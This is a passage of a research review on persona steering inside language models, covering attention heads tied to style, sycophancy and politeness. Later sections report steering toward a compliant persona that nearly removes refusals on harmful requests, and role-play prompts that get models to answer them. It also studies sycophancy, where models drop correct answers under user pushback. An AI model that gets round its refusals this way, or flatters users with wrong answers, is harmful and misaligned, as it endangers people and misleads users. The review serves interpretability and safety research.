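The humorous replies answer a question about recycling. The first compares plastic bottles to friends from kindergarten. The last consists largely of the word "like" and has lost much of its humour. Steering away from a trait also damaged the text, but more slowly.

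Other researchers have measured similar drops in quality. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies had an average coherence of 49.3, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. Their relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that coherence fell as steering grew stronger.

MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the generated text incoherent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so the model can answer with a single letter, but in a long reply each odd word becomes part of the input for the next one, and errors can build up. If the steering in the MMLU test also acted only on reply tokens, it had very little text to act on.

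Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under an unsteered copy of the model, did not track the collapse in Qwen either. One reason may be that endless repetition is easy to predict. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, fell modestly and only after coherence had collapsed. Refusal studies that use short benchmark answers to check for damage could therefore miss this kind of failure.

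Izawa and colleagues blame the residual stream, which carries everything earlier layers have written, including facts, places and dates. A persona vector extracted there therefore contains differences unrelated to the persona, and a large coefficient magnifies them too. Steering can also affect related traits. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. Izawa and colleagues looked for the components that first write the persona into the stream, hoping that steering there would do less damage.

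### The layer where the direction turns

They computed persona vectors at the input and output of both the attention sublayer and the MLP in every layer. A vector computed from an input describes the whole residual stream at that point, while one computed from an output describes only what that sublayer adds.

They then compared the residual-stream vectors from different layers by cosine similarity. The vector's direction changed gradually in early layers, turned sharply after attention layer 20 in Qwen and attention layer 14 in Llama, then stayed nearly constant until the end of the network.

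A sharp turn means a layer has added a large vector in a new direction. Suppose the persona vector is $(1,0)$ before an attention layer, and the layer adds $(0,3)$. The result, $(1,3)$, has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the original. If later layers add little, or add more along $(1,3)$, the direction stays the same. A stable direction therefore does not prove that later layers add nothing to the persona.

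Before the turn, the outputs of neighbouring attention and MLP sublayers tended to point in opposite directions and partly cancel. After it, they were largely perpendicular.

The turn might have reflected a change in processing that happens at that depth for any text. To check, Izawa and colleagues averaged ordinary activations over replies to 1,000 general questions and compared those averages across layers in the same way. Llama showed no sharp change at layer 14, but Qwen showed a weaker version of the persona pattern, so the control is less decisive for Qwen.

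They also steered at the output of each sublayer in turn, with a neutral system message and a coefficient of 2.5. Steering an MLP output had little effect on the trait. Steering an attention output had a large effect at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, except that layer 19 worked best for hallucination in Qwen.

This test depends partly on the geometry because the coefficient multiplies each sublayer's own persona vector. A sublayer whose output differs more between personas therefore receives a larger push. A test with pushes of equal length would show whether layers 20 and 14 are especially sensitive or were just pushed harder.

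### Scoring the heads in that layer

The next step was to divide the attention output of the chosen layer among its heads. Let $\Delta a^{l,h}$ be the average vector that head $h$ of layer $l$ writes in character minus the average it writes in plain replies, and let $\Delta \mathrm{Attn}^{l}$ be the same difference for the whole attention sublayer. The head contribution score is their dot product:

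$$s_{l,h} = \Delta a^{l,h} \cdot \Delta \mathrm{Attn}^{l}$$

A head scores high if its output changes a lot between the two conditions and changes in the same direction as the layer as a whole. Because the outputs of the heads add up to the layer's output, the scores add up to a fixed total:

$$\sum_h s_{l,h} = \lVert \Delta \mathrm{Attn}^{l} \rVert^2$$

Dividing a head's score by this total gives its share of the layer's persona signal. Siu and colleagues divided the refusal direction among components in the same way.

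For example, suppose three heads change by $(3,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,0)$. The layer changes by $(4,0)$, and the heads score 12, 8 and −4, which add up to 16. The third head partly cancels the other two, and Izawa and colleagues call such heads anti-correlated.

In each model, the same three heads, out of 28 in Qwen's layer and 32 in Llama's, scored high for all six traits. Izawa and colleagues named them style modulation heads. A head could score high just because it writes long vectors, so they repeated the ranking with cosine similarity, which ignores length, and the same heads ranked highest.

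Steering any one of the three heads alone, with a coefficient of 7.5, raised the trait scores. The head with the strongest effect varied by trait, so the heads are not interchangeable. Hallucination in Qwen is again an exception, because the researchers used three other heads, in layer 19, for the later steering experiments on that trait. A single group of three heads for every trait therefore describes Llama better than Qwen.

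### Removing the heads

To test whether a model needs these heads to adopt a persona, Izawa and colleagues gave it a system message that asked for the trait and zeroed the heads' outputs at every token of the prompt and reply. In Qwen, they first zeroed the high-scoring heads in layer 20, then also those in layers 15 and 19, where steering had had some effect too. Trait scores fell steeply, but hardly changed further when the researchers also zeroed high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18, where steering had done little. Zeroing random heads caused no such fall. The results in Llama were similar.

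Coherence and MMLU scores held steady, so the model did not simply need these heads to write sensible text. IFEval scores also held steady when the researchers removed heads from Qwen's layers 20 and 15. This is a stronger control than many of the refusal ablations had, because it shows both that the choice of heads matters and that the model keeps other abilities.

The experiment does not show that the three heads in layer 20 are enough to explain the persona, because the steep fall came from removing heads in three layers. It also does not show what the heads do. The persona came from an instruction, so a head that carries information from the system message to the reply could be mistaken for a style head, since without it the model would not use the instruction and would answer plainly. The stable IFEval scores are evidence against a general failure to follow instructions, but IFEval mostly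 tests things such as length and format, which other heads might handle.

Some attention heads respond to a persona's description. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three forms of sycophancy and found a head that gave an extra 22 to 23% of its attention to the persona's description, whichever of the three forms it described. Another head shifted its attention even more, and would have looked more important on an attention map alone, but its shift was a result of the persona and did not cause it.

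Heads can also pick up a persona from the model's earlier replies. In a preliminary experiment with Qwen3 32B, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) edited the stored keys and values that later tokens read through attention, but only for the assistant's earlier turns and only in layers 32 to 47. The persona of the next reply changed even though the text of the conversation stayed the same. The 2023 Llama 2 experiments on six heads suggested something similar for refusal, because the model kept refusing after the researchers stopped altering its activations.

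Nobody has yet shown which of these sources the style modulation heads use. Separately patching the heads' outputs at the system message and at the reply would help distinguish the sources.

### Steering only the heads

Izawa and colleagues then tested whether steering at the heads preserves coherence. They compared five places to add a persona vector: the residual stream after the MLP, the residual stream after attention, the attention output before it joins the stream, the three heads alone, and the three heads together with the anti-correlated ones. At each place, they tried to bring out a trait under a neutral system message and to suppress it under a message that asked for it. With six traits, this made twelve conditions per model.

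Comparing the places at one coefficient would be unfair, because a coefficient of 5 on three heads changes the model much less than a coefficient of 5 on the whole stream. The researchers instead varied the coefficient and recorded the trait score $t$ and coherence score $c$ at each strength. Let $P$ be the set of these pairs for one place. For any required level of coherence, they took the highest trait score that met it, then averaged over all levels from 80 upwards:

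$$t_P(c) = \max\{t' : (t',c') \in P,\ c' \ge c\}, \qquad \text{Score} = \frac{1}{c_{\max} - 80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t_P(c)\,dc$$

The upper limit $c_{\max}$ is the highest coherence that all five places could reach. Suppose $c_{\max}$ is 90, and one place gives a trait score of 20 at coherence 95, 60 at coherence 88 and 90 at coherence 70. The last result doesn't count, because its coherence is below 80. The best trait score is 60 for required coherence levels between 80 and 88, and 20 for levels between 88 and 90, so the average is 52.

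Steering the three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The table shows three examples where the aim was to strengthen the trait.

| Where the vector enters | Humorous, Qwen | Loser, Llama | Hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
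| Three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Three heads and anti-correlated heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

The advantage varied widely. For humour in Qwen, the three heads scored about twice as high as the residual stream or the attention output. For the loser persona in Llama, they were only slightly better than the whole attention output. Adding the anti-correlated heads usually made the results worse, although the researchers had expected those heads to protect coherence.

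Llama's three exceptions were all attempts to strengthen a safety-related trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination). In each, steering the stream after attention worked best, and steering the three heads came second. When the researchers strengthened such traits, steering the stream also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did. They infer that harmful replies involve more than style and rely on circuits that overlap with those for facts and instructions.

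However, the exceptions depend partly on the scoring. Izawa and colleagues also scored the lower edge of each trade-off curve. By that measure, the three heads were best for evil and sycophancy in Llama, but not for hallucination or the loser persona. For evil, all five places scored very low, at most 3.8 in Qwen and 6.1 in Llama, so small differences between them are weak evidence of where the trait is located.

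The heads' advantage was more consistent in suppressing traits. They had the best score on both measures in all twelve suppression conditions across the two models. Suppression may be easier because it moves the model back towards its usual manner.

The comparison may also favour the heads slightly, because all five places were in the layer that the researchers had chosen for its attention output. In Llama this was layer 14, but Chen and colleagues had recommended layer 16 for steering the residual stream, so steering the stream might have worked better there. Even so, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found an advantage for heads with a different trait. Steering heads gave more stable control, while steering the residual stream or several MLPs often produced garbled or repetitive text.

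### A judge that is also a model

GPT-4.1-mini judged both axes of the trade-off, trait expression and coherence. Izawa and colleagues checked its scores against three human annotators, who chose the reply in each pair that showed more of the trait or was more coherent. The annotators agreed with the judge in 92.8% of comparisons for traits and 91.7% for coherence. But each pair combined a reply that the judge had scored above 80 with one that it had scored between 10 and 30. The check therefore shows that the judge can tell very good text from very bad, but not that it can tell a coherence of 82 from one of 88. This matters because the score counts only levels above 80.

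The judge's instructions reserve a coherence score of 100 for answers with no hallucinations or other signs of confusion. A model that succeeds in making up facts can therefore lose coherence points, which makes the trade-off for the hallucination persona look worse than it is. Coherence scores may also be too low for the passionate persona. The annotators noticed that replies with low coherence scores often used whole words in capitals and few line breaks, and capitals are also a natural way to express passion.

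The trait scores probably don't depend on one particular judge. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-20b score the same steered replies from Qwen2.5 7B for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The two judges' scores followed similar curves as the steering changed. That comparison did not cover coherence.

### More layers in larger models

Izawa and colleagues extended their search to two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B-A3B. The second is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs and each token uses only a few of them. Both models had heads with high contribution scores that raised the trait when steered, but these heads were spread over several layers.

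In Gemma, steering the attention output worked at six layers between 18 and 28, and the persona vector changed direction sharply more than once. Coherence stayed high even when the trait score reached its maximum, so steering at these layers caused little of the incoherence that had motivated the search. In the mixture-of-experts model, no single layer stood out in the geometry. Steering worked best at layer 27, 32 or 39, depending on the trait. The contribution score was also a weaker predictor of the effect of steering a head.

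The researchers suggest that a larger model can spread a function over more layers. Two larger models are too few to test this, especially since both differ from the smaller ones in architecture. The finding that three heads in one layer rank highest for persona is therefore limited to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Even in models of that size, persona information exists well before the layer where its direction turns. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in most models, probes could detect a reply's personality starting at about layers 5 to 12. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) used patching to study how an assigned persona changes a model's answers to factual questions. It found that early MLPs enriched the tokens that named the persona, and attention in the middle layers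 then used the result to shape the answer. On this account, attention heads pass on persona information that other components have already computed.

MLPs also respond to personality in ways that depend on the topic of conversation. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) looked for neurons whose activity differed between contrasting personality prompts. These neurons were most common in the middle layers, and their activity varied considerably with the topic. Izawa and colleagues averaged across 20 questions per trait, which would hide a component that matters for only one or two topics.

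No one seems to have independently replicated the three-head result. Zeng and colleagues cite it, but they steer the residual stream rather than individual heads. Anyone repeating the Llama experiments would first have to work out which heads to use, because the published head numbers include both 0 and 32, which would require 33 heads, and a layer has only 32.

### Emotion, length and formality

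The closest comparison is *Do LLMs "Feel"?* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), which studied emotional tone, mainly in Llama 3.2 3B. They asked the model to respond to everyday events with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each event, they subtracted the average activation over all six emotions from the activation for each one, which removed most of what was specific to the event. They then averaged over events to get a direction for each emotion.

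To rank the heads in a layer, they zeroed each one and measured how much the residual stream's component along the emotion's direction fell. They then removed the top one to eight heads from every layer at once and measured the effect on new events. The emotion signal fell steeply with the first few heads per layer, then levelled off. Removing MLP neurons gave the same pattern, and most of the drop came from the first two to four neurons in each layer.

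Even two heads per layer add up to 56 across the model's 28 layers, compared with only three style modulation heads. The researchers ranked heads within each layer and removed the same number from every layer, so the heads they removed were bound to be spread across the model, and the experiment could not have shown that one layer matters much more than the rest. They measured the effect of the ablations on the signal along a direction, not on the tone of the text. In a separate test that did use the text, strengthening the selected heads and neurons together produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering.

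The clearest disagreement with Izawa and colleagues is over the role of MLPs. They found that steering an MLP output did little for persona. Both results can be true, because a few neurons may help build up the signal across many layers even though adding a vector to any single MLP output achieves little.

*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) traced control over text length to attention outputs in the lower layers. Scaling certain entries of those outputs made the text longer or shorter, and human readers judged that it stayed informative. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) found that three heads in layer 18 of a model write more strongly as a sentence approaches the length the user asked for. Both studies concern a requested length, and a model that is wordy by default may rely on other components.

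Formality does not seem to have a comparable study, but researchers have selected heads for style in general. *DRESSing Up LLM* (2025) trained a probe on each head to distinguish between answers with the same content but different styles, then edited only the heads whose probes were most accurate. Matching the content prevents a probe from scoring well by detecting the topic. As with other probes, high accuracy does not show that the model uses what the probe detects.

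*Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) selected one set of heads in this way for style and another for truthfulness, and found that the sets overlapped. Editing the shared heads to change the tone could therefore also make answers less accurate. Izawa and colleagues saw no fall in MMLU scores when they removed their style heads, but a multiple-choice test would not show whether the model's longer replies had become less truthful.

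## Agreement with the user and politeness

One form of sycophancy is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* measures this in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B by asking them questions from TruthfulQA, then objecting to their answers with phrases such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model replaced with wrong ones.

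Gemma switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 21% of all questions and stayed correct on 31%, so it abandoned about 40% of its initially correct answers. It also corrected a wrong answer on 11% of questions, and a model that never changed its answer would lose these corrections. An apology does not count as sycophancy if the answer stays correct. The sycophantic persona that Izawa and colleagues studied is different because it is requested in a system message.

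### Patching and pinpoint tuning

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early search for the attention heads behind agreement with the user in Llama 2 Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. When users challenged its answers, Llama 2 13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions and abandoned 81.11% of its correct answers.

The researchers used path patching, replacing one head's output in a conversation where the user objects with its output from a version where the user agrees. They measured how much this lowered the score of "Apologies" relative to "Yes", the first word of a reply that keeps the original answer. About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect, and the strongest lowered this relative score by 5.1%. In Llama 2 13B, the 64 highest-ranked heads gave 46% of their attention to the objection and the template tokens after it, compared with 15% for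 the other heads.

As the researchers mean-ablated more of these heads, the share of replies with an apology fell from 100% to 18%. Accuracy after the objection changed much less, rising from 30% to a little over 40%. The heads seem to affect the apology more than the answer, perhaps because the researchers selected them by their effect on the word "Apologies".

The next step was pinpoint tuning, which trains only the selected heads. In the training conversations, a model kept its correct answers but apologised for wrong ones and revised them. The table compares the results for Llama 2 13B. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems mentioned earlier.

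| Part of the model trained | Replies that admitted no mistake (%) | Correct answers kept (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| Whole model | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 |
| 64 selected heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads (average of five runs) | 60.1 | 74.1 | not reported |

Training 64 random heads achieved 55 of the 68 percentage points gained by training the selected heads, so most of the improvement did not depend on which heads were trained. Protecting the model's mathematical ability did not require selecting heads either. LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, raised GSM8K accuracy to 37.9% and kept 79.7% of correct answers. Training the selected heads still kept the most correct answers.

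Pinpoint tuning hardly affected how often the model agreed with users' opinions. On survey questions about philosophy, politics and language research, the model matched the user's stated view 83.5% of the time before tuning and 81.3% afterwards. Training the whole model did little better, at 80.7%.

### Probes and steering at three sites

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, published in January 2026, located the sycophancy signal by training logistic regression probes to separate dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it kept its correct answer. In Gemma, probe accuracy peaked at 99.6% for the residual stream (layer 15) and 97.3% for MLP outputs (around layer 10). Only a small subset of attention heads reached high accuracy, mostly in the middle layers. The pattern was even more selective in Llama.

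The two kinds of dialogue contain different second replies, and the sycophantic ones typically open with an apology, so a probe could reach these accuracies just by recognising the apology. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, which fits this explanation.

The researchers also compared the 32 heads whose probes were most accurate with the 32 whose probes were least accurate. During the apology and second answer, the first group attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, including the objection and the model's apology. The second group spread its attention more evenly. The researchers suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the objection. But steering changes a head's output after the head has computed its attention, so it can only affect attention in later heads. The changed output may be enough to explain the effect, without any change in attention.

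The researchers compared steering against the probe direction in the best heads, in the MLPs and in the residual stream. They also tried random directions and a system message that told the model to stay truthful and not agree blindly. The table gives the sycophancy rate, then accuracy before and after the objection.

| Intervention | Gemma: sycophancy rate (%) | Gemma: accuracy (%) | Llama: sycophancy rate (%) | Llama: accuracy (%) |
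|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 52.4, 42.6 | 51.7 | 51.8, 37.2 |
| System message | 40.7 | 62.8, 48.1 | 37.5 | 58.5, 48.2 |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1 | 50.0, 42.7 | 42.7 | 54.2, 39.0 |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4 | 54.8, 53.6 | 25.0 | 51.2, 49.3 |
| Probe direction, MLPs | 43.9 | 50.0, 39.6 | 44.4 | 53.8, 39.8 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 51.8, 46.9 | 44.2 | 52.4, 39.0 |

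Steering the heads worked best in both models and hardly changed the accuracy of first answers. The evidence is much stronger for Llama. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, on which Llama's switches to wrong answers would have fallen from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84. Steering the heads in a random direction also lowered Llama's rate, but only a third as much. Gemma's switches would have fallen from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a difference that could be due to chance.

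The same arithmetic shows that accuracy after the objection improved for different reasons in the two models. With steering, Llama kept about 22 more correct answers and corrected slightly fewer wrong ones. Gemma kept eight more correct answers and corrected ten more wrong ones, so steering did not just make it less likely to change its answers.

With the same settings, head steering lowered Gemma's sycophancy rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. Llama's rate fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, about the same drop as with the system message, and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC.

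Steering could also change the model's answer while leaving its polite tone intact. The researchers asked whether *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans. After the objection, the steered model still apologised and said the user was right to question it, but then repeated its correct answer (humans).

### Does the model register the error?

A model may give in to a mistaken user because it has no internal signal that the user is wrong, or despite having one. The January study compared its sycophancy direction with the truthful direction from Inference-Time Intervention, described earlier. About a third of the top 32 heads were the same for both. Within heads, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, so they were only weakly opposed. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness made both its first and second answers more accurate but left the sycophancy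 rate unchanged. The researchers conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms.

Pandey (2026) disputes this separation in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. The study covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and uses a single message in which the user proposes an answer and asks whether it is correct. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output changed between wrong and correct proposals, and made a second ranking using plain true or false statements. Between 40 and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, with a median of 67%.

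The two studies' results may conflict because they rest on different comparisons. In the January study, the user always objects, and cases where the model gives in are compared with cases where it stands firm. Both of Pandey's rankings compare wrong claims with correct ones, so heads that detect errors should rank high in both, whether or not they influence how the model responds to the error. The signals a model uses to detect errors could be different from those that make it give in.

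It is also harder to show that a model registers an error when it agrees with a wrong claim. Pandey's averages cover wrong claims in general, and Gemma 2 2B agreed with only 28% of them, so the signal could come mainly from claims it rejected. Qwen3 8B is a better case because it agreed with every wrong claim in a test set, yet 25 of its top 34 heads were the same in both rankings.

Removing the shared heads had different effects in different models. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing 13 heads raised agreement with wrong claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69% before and 70% after). This suggests that the heads help the model resist wrong claims. In Qwen3 8B, zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Accuracy on true-or-false questions stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing, so it is not evidence that the model kept its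 knowledge. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing 57 shared heads with their average output had no clear effect. Patching the same heads did shift the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing, so they can influence the model even though it does not depend on them.

### Agreeing about opinions and agreeing for different reasons

Pandey also tested agreement with opinions, which involves no factual error, using claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". Many of the heads that ranked high for factual errors also ranked high for opinions. However, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. Zeroing the shared heads had small effects on agreement with opinions, with opposite signs in different models. Pinpoint tuning's weak effect on opinion questions is consistent with this difference between opinions and factual errors.

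Models may also agree in different ways. *Gotta Catch them all* used system messages to give Gemma 2 9B personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and put them in 948 situations involving social pressure. A judge model that saw only the replies and chose from five labels recognised the approval-seeking persona 72% of the time, but the conflict-avoiding one only 18.7%. Probes on Gemma's activations separated all three personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The different system messages make the personas easy to separate, but probes still reached 96.7% when the situation alone called for each kind of agreement.

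The researchers then reduced each persona's effect on the residual stream to eight directions. Adding these directions under a neutral system message reproduced 98% of the behavioural change for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing them from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect on next-token prediction that zeroing the whole layer had. Zeroing a layer does severe damage, so this is a demanding comparison. Still, the result resembles that for the six refusal heads in Llama 2, which were sufficient but not necessary.

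Among the 96 heads in the six layers examined, 26 mattered more for the warmth persona than for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance, and none was specific to either of those two. Approval-seeking was still the easiest persona to produce with a few directions, so a behaviour that is easy to steer need not come from a few specialised heads.

### Steering politeness from one token

Researchers have steered politeness along a direction, but no study seems to have traced it to particular attention heads in a chat model. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) examined a convolutional network that rated how polite requests were but did not write replies. Clusters of its neurons matched known politeness strategies and pointed to two new ones, involving indefinite pronouns and punctuation.

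Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered politeness, positive sentiment and refusal in two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models. For politeness, they computed a difference-in-means vector from the residual stream at the last prompt token, using 100 polite and 100 impolite sentences. Steering usually continues at every new token, but their method, prefix steering, stops after a few tokens. Its shortest form changes only the last prompt token.

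They expected a brief intervention to work because a prompt also acts only at the start. For a single attention head, they prove that changing an existing token can have the same effect as adding a prompt token. Suppose the head gives the existing token a weight $a_t$ and reads the value $v_t$ from it, and would give the added token a weight $a_p$ and read $v_p$. These are the weights before the head rescales them to add up to 1. The changed token has the same effect as both together if its weight and value are

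$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

For example, if the weights are 3 and 1, the changed token needs a weight of 4 and a value that is three quarters $v_t$ and one quarter $v_p$. The proof requires a change that affects the token's key but not its value, and it holds the rest of the context fixed. One steering vector may not meet these conditions for every head at once, so the result does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

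In the experiments, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to general ability, though continuous steering was sometimes stronger. For politeness, a written instruction also worked well. In a separate test with mathematics problems, the effect of steering at the start lasted through the model's written reasoning and changed how it formatted its final answer.

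The beginning of a reply can therefore be enough to set its tone, but the experiments did not test whether a later intervention could reverse it. The judge also gave each reply a single label, polite or not, so the labels cannot show whether politeness faded towards the end.

Zhu and Zhu leave open how the effect persists. Later tokens can attend to the altered prompt token and to the polite words already written. The experiments described earlier on stored keys and values and on steered reasoning make both routes plausible. Researchers could separate the routes by restoring the prompt token's original keys and values after the first few words of the reply and checking whether the rest stays polite.

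The meaning of the politeness direction is also uncertain. It was computed from sentences the model read, and the test prompts were impolite, so steering may have made the model respond as if the user had been polite instead of directly changing its own manner.

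## How persona changes refusal

Giving a chat model a character can change which requests it refuses, even when the character has nothing to do with harm. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) assigned models sociodemographic personas and counted false refusals. Several personas, including "Black", "White" and "transgender woman", raised the refusal rate, although the choice of model mattered more. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that the user's apparent identity also affects refusal. These results don't show whether the same parts of the network produce both persona and refusal.

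### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied how persona and refusal interact in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models in which Izawa and colleagues found style modulation heads. They computed a persona direction from eight system messages that asked for full, direct answers and eight that asked for evasive ones, each combined with 15 questions. A judge model filtered the replies, leaving about 200 examples of each type. The persona direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last prompt token. They computed the refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests.

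Some of the evasive messages explicitly told the model to refuse, so the persona direction partly captures the difference between complying and refusing. This makes it less independent of refusal than a direction for humour would be.

The researchers tested the models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Steering towards the compliant persona lowered the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. Many of the other replies were not harmful. Of the steered Llama model's replies, 42.2% counted as harmful and 56.2% as "degenerate", meaning neither a refusal nor harmful. The degenerate category is hard to interpret because it also includes 25.9% of the unsteered Qwen model's replies. A normal model rarely produces that much nonsense, so the category probably includes refusals that the phrase matching missed.

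Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal while the steering continued, either by adding the refusal direction at other layers or by projecting out the persona direction. The table gives each layer's position relative to the layer where they added the steering vector, which is about two thirds of the way through the network.

| Change made in addition to steering | Llama: refusals (%) | Qwen: refusals (%) |
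|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Refusal added six layers earlier | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Refusal added two layers later | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Refusal added two and four layers later | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Persona removed two layers earlier | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Persona removed at the same layer | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Persona removed two layers later | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Persona removed four layers later | 49.8 | 38.3 |
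| Random direction removed two layers later | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Zhong and Li conclude that the steered model still computes a refusal signal, but that the persona stops late layers from expressing it, an effect they call gating.

Two of the results follow from the experiment's design and would occur wherever the persona normally acts. Removing the persona direction at the layer where the researchers add it cancels the steering, so refusal should return to its normal rate. Removing it two layers earlier cannot affect a vector that they have not yet added. The later removals are more informative. Removing the direction four layers later restored less refusal than removing it two layers later, as expected if the layers in between had already responded to the vector. Researchers could test whether late layers have a special role by creating the persona with a system message and then removing its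 direction at each layer in turn.

The failure of the early refusal vector is also ambiguous. With that vector added, Llama Guard labelled 98.1% of Llama's replies unsafe, but another judge found almost no harmful information in them (an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3). This disagreement suggests that the intervention had disrupted the text. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the vector early may cause a separate kind of failure.

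The random control shows that projection alone does not restore refusal. But a random direction usually accounts for very little of an activation, so removing it changes almost nothing. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show whether the original fall in refusal was specific to the persona, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

### Different directions can still interfere

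At the steering layer, the persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. These overlaps are well above chance, since two random directions in spaces of this size typically have a similarity of about ±0.016. Zhong and Li argue that the persona vector cannot work by directly cancelling refusal, because that would require a similarity near −1. But a long vector can cancel a good deal of the refusal component even when the overlap is small. A persona vector 20 units long would lower that component by 3.6 units in Llama and 5.6 in Qwen. Whether that stops a refusal depends on how far the model was above its refusal threshold.

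Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured how much such overlaps matter. They steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness while using a simple attack on the models' refusals. In five models, the more similar a trait's vector was to the refusal direction, the less often the attack succeeded, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Removing the overlapping part from each vector reduced the average effect on the attack's success rate by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. Most of the effect must therefore have come through something else, perhaps other refusal directions, or later layers that turned the rest of the vector into a change in refusal.

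A role-play prompt can lead a model to answer harmful requests even when the direction it adds is similar to the refusal direction. In Mistral 7B, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a similarity of +0.74 between the two directions, yet the prompt led the model to answer 86% of harmful requests. Strengthening refusal and removing the role-play direction together reduced that share to 51%.

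### The default assistant

Post-training gives chat models a default character, a helpful assistant. To compare this character with others, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles each, with 1,200 replies per role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the replies in which it took on the role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was very close to the reviewer and consultant end.

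The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for fully played roles. Steering pretrained models with no chat training along this axis made them describe themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. Post-training seems to have built on characters the models had already learned.

A model can move along the axis without an attack. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the assistant end. They drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own consciousness. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis.

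To test whether drift leads to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions. They followed each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. Openings further from the assistant end led to more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explained about 15 to 27% of the variation. The role mattered too. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

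These tests measured how often models gave harmful answers, which can fall without a rise in refusals. When the researchers steered models towards the assistant persona during persona-based attacks, harmful answers became much less common, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often than refusing, the models engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer.

Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which changes an activation only if its component along the axis falls below a set minimum $\tau$:

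$$x' = x + \max\big(\tau - \hat{v} \cdot x,\; 0\big)\,\hat{v}$$

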